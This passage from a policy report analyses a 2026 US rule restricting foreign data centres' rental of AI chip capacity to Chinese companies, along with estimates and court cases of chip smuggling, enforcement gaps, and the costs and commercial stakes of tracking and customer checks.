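The presumption gives sellers a strong reason to turn away secretive buyers and gives data centres a reason to keep good records. It does less to prevent false answers. A dishonest operator could send a list of customers that omitted their Chinese parent companies, and a seller with no cause to doubt the list would have some evidence of good faith. The seller would be worse off with an honest operator that refused to answer for privacy reasons. BIS can reduce this problem by checking a sample of the records itself.

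### Duties of sellers, operators and resellers

A company that sells chips or servers to a foreign data centre must:

- obtain and keep information about the data centre's customer checks
- resolve any red flag before it ships
- get a licence if it knows that the data centre exceeds the threshold or will exceed it
- tell the recipient in writing, when it ships without a licence, that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission
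- obey any individual notice from BIS that a particular shipment needs a licence

The data centre's operator must:

- find out who owns and controls its customers, and give sellers enough information about its checks
- add up the access it gives to restricted companies, including access at linked sites
- get a licence before a new rental or a change of use takes the total above 12 million TPP
- apply for a licence if it was already above the threshold when the rule came out

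A reseller's duties depend on whether it sells chips or computing capacity. A reseller that buys and resells servers has the seller's duties, including the written notice. One that holds the chips and rents out their computing power has the operator's duties. A reseller that only rents capacity from an operator and passes it on may never possess the chips, and it is less certain that it needs its own licence. But access through an intermediary still counts towards the operator's total, so the operator has to ask whom the reseller serves. Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and give the operator the right to audit, suspend and end the service.

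The law firms don't quite agree on how long the seller's responsibility lasts. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a continuing duty to monitor what happens to the chips. National Law Review says that after a change of use, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs permission, though it also advises suppliers to watch for changes after delivery. A seller can't on its own see a data centre's new customers, so the practical answer is probably to require the buyer to report them.

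Katten also advises lenders. A bank that has financed a data centre could lose money if BIS cut off the borrower's supply or stopped a large rental, so Katten suggests that loan agreements treat a breach of the export rules as a default.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Operators that were already giving restricted companies "significant" computing power must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant" separately, but WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million TPP threshold. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out had 30 days to arrive under the old conditions.

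Operators must have the licence by the deadline, and applying by then may not be enough. Legal 500 asks what happens to a company that applied in time but is still waiting in February. BIS will have only 29 days between the end of the comment period and the deadline, so operators can't count on a revised rule to help them.

The rule has one exception, for computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which is software that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, as online shops and social media companies do. The supplier must send BIS information about the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. A Chinese shopping company could use 2,000 H100s in Germany to choose which shoes to show each visitor. If it also used them to write product descriptions, the exception wouldn't apply, because the system would be creating new content.

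Ranking models also need training, which could look like other AI training from outside. An operator would therefore largely have to take the customer's word that all 2,000 chips were serving the shop. Katten has found a more basic problem, that the rule's text and preamble conflict. The text exempts recommender systems without a time limit, while the preamble lets operators continue serving them for 90 days and then requires a licence. A company that plans to rely on the exception should ask BIS which version it will apply.

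### Licences for five countries, and the position of the UAE

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate from section 744.24. It covers shipments to and within them, whatever the chips are for. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It will consider applications case by case, weighing American security and foreign policy, the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. About 45 countries now have a licence requirement of this kind, according to *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more.

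For recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, monthly reports replace the licence. Each report is due by the first business day of the next month. So American companies can keep building data centres in Malaysia without waiting for BIS to approve each shipment, while their Malaysian competitors cannot. This exemption doesn't affect section 744.24.

The two controls overlap as follows for a data centre with 3,000 H100s:

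| Data centre and restricted customers | Licence because of the country | Licence under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, none | Yes | No |
| American company in Malaysia, none | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American company in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese company | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| German company in Germany, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese company | No | Yes |
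| German company in Germany, 500 H100s for a Chinese company | No | No |
| American company in Virginia, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese company | No | No |

BIS has threatened countries and companies that evade the rule with consequences including import restrictions, a lower status in the export-control system and a place on the Entity List. This puts pressure on governments such as Malaysia's to watch the data centres in their countries, even though the licence duties fall on companies.

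Law firms describe the position of the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight presents a new licence requirement with an exception for approved companies, while *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* explains that the rule preserves favourable treatment that BIS introduced in July 2026. Most shipments need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them, and no licence is needed if the recipient and every user are on an approved list. Both accounts agree that chips for companies outside the list need a licence. The favourable treatment doesn't override the remote-access control, so an approved Emirati company would still need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

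### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. WilmerHale is unsure that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of BIS's powers, authorizes every part of the control. The Act lets BIS control goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised for years that computing capacity was none of these.

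BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would remove the doubt by giving the agency express power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

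BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that the agency lacked the power. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they already claim, so that companies have less reason to sue. But WilmerHale reports that Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority, and opponents of the rule would quote that description in court.

The argument against BIS is weakest for new shipments. Export law has long allowed BIS to ask what a buyer will do with a chip, including whether the buyer will rent it to a Chinese company. BIS also has a reasonable case on changes of use, since its definition of a transfer already includes them. An opponent could reply that a data centre operator uses its chips in the same way whether the tenant comes from Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

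The 90-day requirement is much harder to defend. Suppose a Malaysian operator has rented the same 1,000 H100s to the same Chinese company since 2024. On 19 November 2026 no chip moved and no use changed, so it is difficult to find an export, re-export or transfer for BIS to license. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS may not need a strong legal argument, however. The operator will want replacement parts and newer chips, so the threat of future restrictions could persuade it to apply anyway.

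### The older control and the 50% test

BIS also said in the preamble that some remote access had been illegal for three years. It bases this on the words "for an entity" in section 744.23(a)(3), the control from October 2023. BIS now reads them to cover a shipment to someone else's data centre if a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user. "Primary" means the company uses more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. BIS says the control "has never been limited" to shipments that a restricted company receives itself, and that companies that broke it should report themselves.

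The 50% test has no minimum size, so it can catch rentals that are too small for the new threshold of 12 million TPP. A German data centre with 600 H100s that rents 500 to a Chinese company provides only 7.9 million TPP. But the Chinese company uses 83% of the site, so under BIS's reading the exporter needed a licence. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese company could rent 49,000 and stay below 50%, although the operator would now need a licence under section 744.24.

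A chip can reasonably be described as "for" a Chinese company that paid for it, wherever the server is. BIS's reading is much less convincing for a customer that only rents. BIS told companies in its 2009 and 2014 opinions that providing computing power was outside the regulations, and it did not warn them in the 2023 control that this had changed. Companies also could not have found the 50% figure in the words "for an entity". National Law Review treats the announcement as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres contestable.

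A company that accepts the invitation to self-report a rental from 2024 may get more lenient treatment, but it also gives BIS evidence of conduct that may have been legal. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before reporting. The uncertainty matters less for new contracts, because operators now know how BIS interprets the control and can keep a restricted customer below half of a site.

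### Data centres inside the United States

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and shipping a chip from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The note on customer checks also refers to the "foreign data center". National Law Review therefore concludes that a Chinese company can still rent computing power from an American site without a licence under this rule, and the limit of 12 million TPP doesn't apply.

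It is less clear how to count chips when a customer uses sites both inside and outside the United States. If a Chinese company has 500 H100s in Virginia and 400 in a linked data centre in Germany, the German chips provide only 6.3 million TPP, but the two sites together provide 14.2 million. The German operator would need a licence only if the chips in Virginia counted too.

A law about remote access itself could cover American data centres, because it wouldn't depend on a chip having crossed a border. Until Congress passes one, the rule gives Chinese companies a reason to move their larger rentals from Malaysia to Virginia. American officials could investigate those rentals more easily than foreign ones, but they wouldn't automatically learn of them, because the 2024 draft requiring American cloud providers to identify foreign customers never took effect.

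## How chips have been diverted and why checks missed it

Some Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad. Others have bought them through companies in Southeast Asia that order servers in their own name and send them on to China. Nobody has an exact count of smuggled chips because smugglers hide their shipments, but researchers have estimated the number from court papers, press investigations and online advertisements.

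### How many chips have reached China

The best-known estimate, from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two kinds of smuggling. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers open a real cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips from server makers and re-export some of them. CNAS multiplied uncertain quantities, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year, and repeated the calculation many times with different plausible values. The estimate extrapolates from known cases.

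CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 advertisements for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling single chips. If every advertiser had that many, the total would be

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

close to the 100,000 that CNAS reports. But only some sellers on one marketplace gave their stock, and some advertisements were probably fake. The search is good evidence that restricted chips were easy to buy in China, but poor evidence of how many there were.

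A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI combined two methods. One multiplies sellers by sales, as CNAS did. The other starts from public allegations:

total smuggled = chips in known allegations × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected.

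Nobody has measured what share of diverted chips is detected. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 of the chips in known allegations reached China, the total diverted there would be a million at a detection rate of 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of that total. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the total would fall by almost 40%. A plea deal supports a much smaller case, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

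ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an estimate between the other two. The table gives the ranges as Epoch AI reports them:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
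| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model.

Customs records are a more independent source. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips if it consisted entirely of AI servers. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as the two countries recording the same goods under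 different headings.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These numbers are much smaller than the estimates, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

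Smugglers have therefore very likely moved at least tens of thousands of chips, and probably hundreds of thousands. Those chips could supply anything from a modest part of China's computing power to most of it, depending on how much smuggling goes undetected.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The case with the largest alleged sum concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped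 them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

Prosecutors allege in an indictment that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers went to China but don't give a total value for those, so Epoch AI assumes it was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

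According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

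The defendants then allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones. Super Micro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto dummies. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during that inspection.

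The trick was not new. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 report in The Information, a technology news site, that smugglers were copying serial numbers onto other servers when they learned of an inspection. Switching the servers on or having the chips sign a challenge would have exposed the dummies. Checking more servers wouldn't have solved the problem. Five random checks would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one missing server if half of Company-1's servers had gone and the inspector could tell a real server from a copy.

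On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, under a plea deal. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by then, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw's trial is set for 2 November. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes.

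### Megaspeed's missing inventory

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The hardware was worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the other roughly 50,000 chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not visited.

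The American investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments on 16 November 2026, reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. By their account, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Seventeen months after the visit, the departments had announced no charges.

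Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware, though the prime minister said there was no evidence that any hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

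The suspicions about Megaspeed are that chips went to China without a licence and that Chinese companies used chips that stayed in Malaysia. The first would have broken the export rules, but BIS's older advice suggests that the rental in Malaysia was often legal before November 2026. An inventory can help establish whether chips went to China, but only customer records can show whether Chinese companies used the ones in Malaysia. C4ADS found a complicated group of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, which would be a reason to investigate both suspicions further.

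### Smaller purchases through several companies

In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud over what buyers had told their suppliers. Two allegedly declared falsely that servers would go only to the authorised end users, and the third allegedly named a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the user, according to MustShareNews' *2 Singaporeans charged in raid over Nvidia chips fraud linked to China*.

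By November 2026 the case involved five people and six companies. Prosecutors allege that two of the companies bought 917 servers from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. At eight accelerators per server, that would be more than 7,300 accelerators in total, but the average purchase would be only 22 servers, or about 180 accelerators. A seller or regulator looking at one order of that size would see an ordinary business purchase. The charges against the buyers concern whether they had reason to link the servers to a crime.

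American prosecutors brought a smaller case in November 2025 over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. It appears to be the one that Epoch AI lists as the "Janford Realtor case", with 400 A100s, the model before the H100. A seller would have good reason to ask why a company with "Realtor" (American English for estate agent) in its name was ordering 400 data centre chips.

### Which check would have worked, and when

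| Case | Weakest link | Registry of owners | Location check | Customer screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Custody after delivery | Little help if Company-1 simply reported that it still had the servers | Probably, when the chips failed to make their first report | Raised concerns before shipment, but insiders allegedly overrode them |
| Megaspeed | Location, owners and possibly use | Could have identified the 50,000 chips Nvidia did not find | Could have confirmed the ones outside China | Could have examined owners before the first sale and tenants later |
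| Singapore purchases | Buyer and declared user | Could have added up the 41 purchases | Only after delivery, if somebody expected a report | Best chance, before the sale |
| November 2025 case | Probably buyer and custody | Could have shown a missing or unexplained transfer | Doubtful, because the A100 predates the H100's signed identity check | Best chance, before the sale |

A location check, such as one that the Chip Security Act would allow, is useful for stopping later orders, though it can't keep the first server out of China. The Justice Department describes the alleged Super Micro scheme as growing bolder over time, so an alarm early in 2024 might have prevented most of the sales. The check would need a deadline for chips to report their location. Company-1 could have explained one missing report by saying that the server was still in its box, but that would have been harder to claim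 about hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers after three months.

Customer screening could catch diversion earliest, but the seller doing the screening wants the sale. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, people inside the seller helped. Screening would be more reliable if the compliance team reported serious holds directly to BIS, so that a sales manager could not quietly remove them. Checks by the chip designer can also help, but they aren't guaranteed to catch diversion. One broker told reporters that his $120 million server order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still lists the deal's 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled.

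### The office that has to catch it

BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote in June 2025, and the White House had requested $313 million for 2026. Only about $55 million went to export enforcement in 2024, and Company-1's alleged purchases were about 45 times that amount. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases.

BIS also had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. One of them handled investigations, inspections and contact with companies across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. An officer with that workload can visit a few suspicious warehouses but can't keep checking every large buyer. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in May 2024. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also limit what it can investigate inside China.

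BIS uses its data to choose which buyers to visit. Commerce says its monitoring led it to Megaspeed in 2024, so the system can identify a suspicious company. It is less useful for finding a particular chip later, because BIS has no general record of each chip's current owner and location. CNAS proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. The monthly reports in the November 2026 rule cover only part of what CNAS proposed. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transit of advanced American AI chips in July 2025, and sharing the permit records could help both governments.

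Manufacturers know more than BIS about their customers, but the law gives them limited reason to investigate fully. CNAS notes that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to investigate red flags properly and chips are then diverted.

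The government says enforcement has since become tougher. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the two departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and claim that penalties have risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration. The number of defendants is direct evidence of more prosecutions. The penalty figure is less informative about smuggling, because it covers all export-control cases and a few large settlements can account for much of the increase.

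### Paying people to report smuggling

Many people can see a diversion that BIS can't. Warehouse workers pack the boxes, freight companies know the destination, and compliance staff know which warnings a manager ignored. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people between 10% and 30% of any fine that their information leads to. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, announced the bipartisan bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it in May 2026. There is no known House vote on it, and like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

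The percentages resemble those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, which awards whistleblowers 10% to 30% of each penalty and has paid them more than $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS thinks several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties above $200 million. An award from a $200 million penalty would be $20 million to $60 million, which might well persuade a manager to risk their career by reporting a violation.

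The comparison with financial markets is only partly encouraging. Companies that sell shares in the United States usually have money there, but a front company in Southeast Asia may have none, and its owners can close it before BIS collects anything. A warehouse worker who exposed it could then get no award. The bill would work best when an American manufacturer or a large foreign cloud company is liable. BIS would also need more investigators to sort good tips from false ones.

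## Cost, commercial interest and conflicts between legal systems

Governments would pay only part of the cost of tracking chips and checking cloud customers. Chip sellers and cloud companies would do much of the work, and some would lose sales. These companies also make many of the public claims about cost, so what each stands to gain or lose matters when assessing those claims.

### What the checks would cost

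BIS estimated that its January 2024 draft, which required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers, would cost the industry between $277,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies the draft would affect. Its tables in the Federal Register (2024) base the low figure on about 20 companies with new work to do and the high figure on 1,837. The higher count includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although BIS thought most of them didn't resell cloud computing.

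The annual costs for one company are more informative:

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an identity-check programme, spread over ten years | $1,256 | $1,256 |
| Checking new customers | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the programme | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying it to the government | $1,729 | $3,617 |

BIS calculated these costs by multiplying hours by wages. It expected a check on one new customer to take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39. It left out the cost of software and lost customers, and assumed that each company would open at most 1,000 new accounts per year. A cloud company that opened a million foreign accounts in a year would spend $39 million at that rate, though it would probably automate most of the work.

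BIS may also have understated its own costs. It puts the cost of reviewing 500 notifications at $409,200. But if two officials each spent 10 hours on every notification, at the stated $102.30 an hour, the total would be $1.02 million.

Apart from checking new customers, the tasks in the table cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. The next table compares those fixed costs with revenue, assuming that a company rents out all its H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour:

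| Number of H100s | Annual revenue | Fixed cost, low estimate | Fixed cost, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $0.56 million | 1.4% of revenue | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | $17.5 million | 0.04% | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | $1.75 billion | Under 0.001% | Under 0.01% |

A company with 32 chips would probably be nearer the low estimate, because the high one allows for a complicated business that revises its programme three times a year. BIS considered exempting small companies but decided against it, because attackers could then use them to reach other systems. The draft did let an American reseller adopt its supplier's programme instead of writing its own, according to the Federal Register (2024).

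Most commenters on BIS's 2021 outline of the plan expected it to burden providers, according to Data Breach Today. Judging by the figures, they seem to have been right about the smallest companies, but the paperwork would cost a company with 1,000 accelerators too little to be a good reason to object.

The November 2026 rule requires more work per customer, because a data centre has to trace ownership through parent companies and shareholders. Even if this took 20 hours of a manager's time, it would cost $2,360. A customer with 758 H100s pays that much in rent in about an hour and a half.

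Tracking chips is also cheap compared with buying them. Even the highest estimate for the timing servers, $12.50 a year per chip across a million chips, is about 0.04% of the $31,000 price implied by the Super Micro case. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the bill's cost to the government at $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That would pay for a network of 500 servers for about a year, so either companies would have to fund such a network or the government would have to rely more on audits. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to analyse the costs of security mechanisms and consult private companies.

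Lost sales could cost far more than the checks. If tracking led the buyers of 1% of a million exported chips to buy elsewhere, sellers would lose $310 million in revenue, about 25 times the annual cost of the largest server network. The commercial dispute is therefore mostly about whether tracking would drive buyers away.

### Who gains and who loses

Nvidia sells chips to data centres worldwide and has often opposed rules that make those sales harder. In January 2025 it called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). That August it argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw in a chip, like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia did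 not object to optional software that the user controls.

Nvidia had changed its position by 30 November 2026, when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. In Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, the company also says it is applying the remote-access rule worldwide. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that it now supports legislation to give that rule a firmer legal basis. Congress was investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed at the time, so the change may reflect political pressure more than a new view of how tracking affects sales.

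Nvidia will have a new head of compliance, who will report to the chief executive and the board. It had first planned for the role to report through a committee, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. An adviser quoted there considers the dual reporting normal, and thinks it matters more who can dismiss the head of compliance and set their pay. If the chief executive has those powers, the head of compliance may find it hard to stop a large sale.

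The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members sell chips, software and cloud services, opposes the Chip Security Act. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location. He objects to a government mandate and would rather give BIS more money and staff. BIS needs both, but his proposal would move the cost from ITI's members to taxpayers.

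Customer checks burden large cloud companies less than small ones, because large companies can spread the fixed costs over billions of dollars of revenue. Microsoft proposed know-your-customer duties for AI cloud services in 2023, but its support is poor evidence that smaller rivals could afford them.

Several measures also favour companies with American headquarters. In Malaysia and the other four newly controlled countries, such companies can file monthly reports instead of waiting for a licence. The Chip Security Act would let them certify their own chips, an option already in a July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025). Nvidia's software requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. One reason for the difference is that American authorities can more easily punish a company based in their own country. But a Malaysian neocloud competing with Microsoft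 in Malaysia has to wait longer for its chips and accept closer monitoring.

Neoclouds with Chinese customers have the most to lose. In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business on new contracts. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and its staff gave the instruction only verbally, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The limit would keep any Chinese customer below the 50% share at which BIS considers it a data centre's primary user.

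Chip sellers then told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers completely if they wanted more chips, according to a CNBC report cited in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The November rule would let a neocloud rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. But the seller earns nothing from that rental and could face a penalty if the neocloud exceeds the limit, so it has good reason to be stricter than the law, even though the neocloud loses business.

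Even a neocloud with no Chinese customers can lose chip shipments. Nvidia stopped shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the rule came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

Companies that sell location software would gain from compulsory tracking. GeoComply, which has such software on more than 200 million devices, backed the Chip Security Act in a February 2026 joint paper with the American Security Fund, a campaign group. The two groups expect location checks to become the main way of complying with the bill, ahead of physical inspections. They point out that online financial companies already check where their users are because of American sanctions rules. The comparison is useful but limited, because a bank can refuse service to a user it can't locate, while a smuggled chip can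 keep working without contacting Nvidia or BIS.

### Would buyers switch to Chinese chips?

The main commercial argument against tracking is that buyers would switch to Chinese chips. They would do so only if they disliked American checks enough to change supplier, could find enough Chinese chips that could do the work, and trusted the Chinese supplier more. The same argument applies to customer screening if it drives away customers the rules were not meant to exclude.

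China's government has objected to the idea of tracking. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

But China has also restricted purchases of American chips to help its own industry. In September 2025 the same regulator told large technology companies not to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The aim was to encourage Chinese replacements, according to Crouse (2025) in *Huang ‘Disappointed’ as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips*. Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres later that year. When the United States agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to selected Chinese customers, Beijing refused to let companies buy them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*.

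Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending on 26 July 2026, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). The United States had not made tracking compulsory at the time, so weak sales in China are poor evidence that tracking drives buyers away. The Chip Security Act would also mostly affect buyers outside China.

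As examples, ITI cites governments that have banned certain American software from official use or want to replace it with open-source programs. These cases show that distrust can affect purchases even when it is unfounded, as ITI says these concerns are. But a government can replace an office program much more easily than a cloud company can replace 10,000 accelerators and the software written for them.

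Chinese chips are also scarce. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology executive told the Financial Times that all of China's domestic suppliers had sold out and that companies were considering less powerful chips. A Malaysian cloud company that rejected Nvidia would have to compete with Chinese buyers for Chinese chips. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, which suggests that domestic chips don't yet meet their needs. The shortage could end as Chinese factories expand.

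ITI expects Chinese companies to advertise their chips as "tracking-free". This might attract buyers who worry more about American surveillance than about Chinese surveillance. ITI says that Chinese telecommunications companies already sell highly sensitive systems to American partners, so some buyers evidently accept the risk of Chinese surveillance.

Fleet Intelligence offers a little direct evidence. It covers more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and many of their owners presumably chose it while it was optional. That is only about 0.5% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, and owners who volunteer are the least likely to object. Nvidia now requires the software for foreign neoclouds, so their orders should provide a better test. The results will be hard to interpret, however, because the new licences and the halted shipments could also reduce orders.

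For now, the argument is weak against a simple location check, because unhappy buyers have few alternatives. It will become stronger if China starts exporting good chips in large numbers. It is already stronger against any duty to report what customers are running, because that would directly affect their business secrets. ITI says that a version of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", and ITI is right to treat this as a bigger commercial risk than locating the chip.

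Customer screening will cost some sales, because its purpose is to stop certain rentals to Chinese companies. CNBC's sources said that sellers seemed to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. If the sellers find new buyers, the loss will fall mostly on the data centres. Nvidia's figure of less than 1% doesn't measure the total loss, because it covers only chips sold directly to China and leaves out foreign data centres with Chinese tenants.

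### When a supplier sees the customer list

Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre must give its chip supplier information about its customer checks. Cloud companies normally keep their customer lists and capacity secret. In 2024, BIS couldn't estimate how many foreign resellers American providers had because the providers treated that information as proprietary. Under its draft that year, providers had to withhold identity records from third parties unless the rules or another law allowed access.

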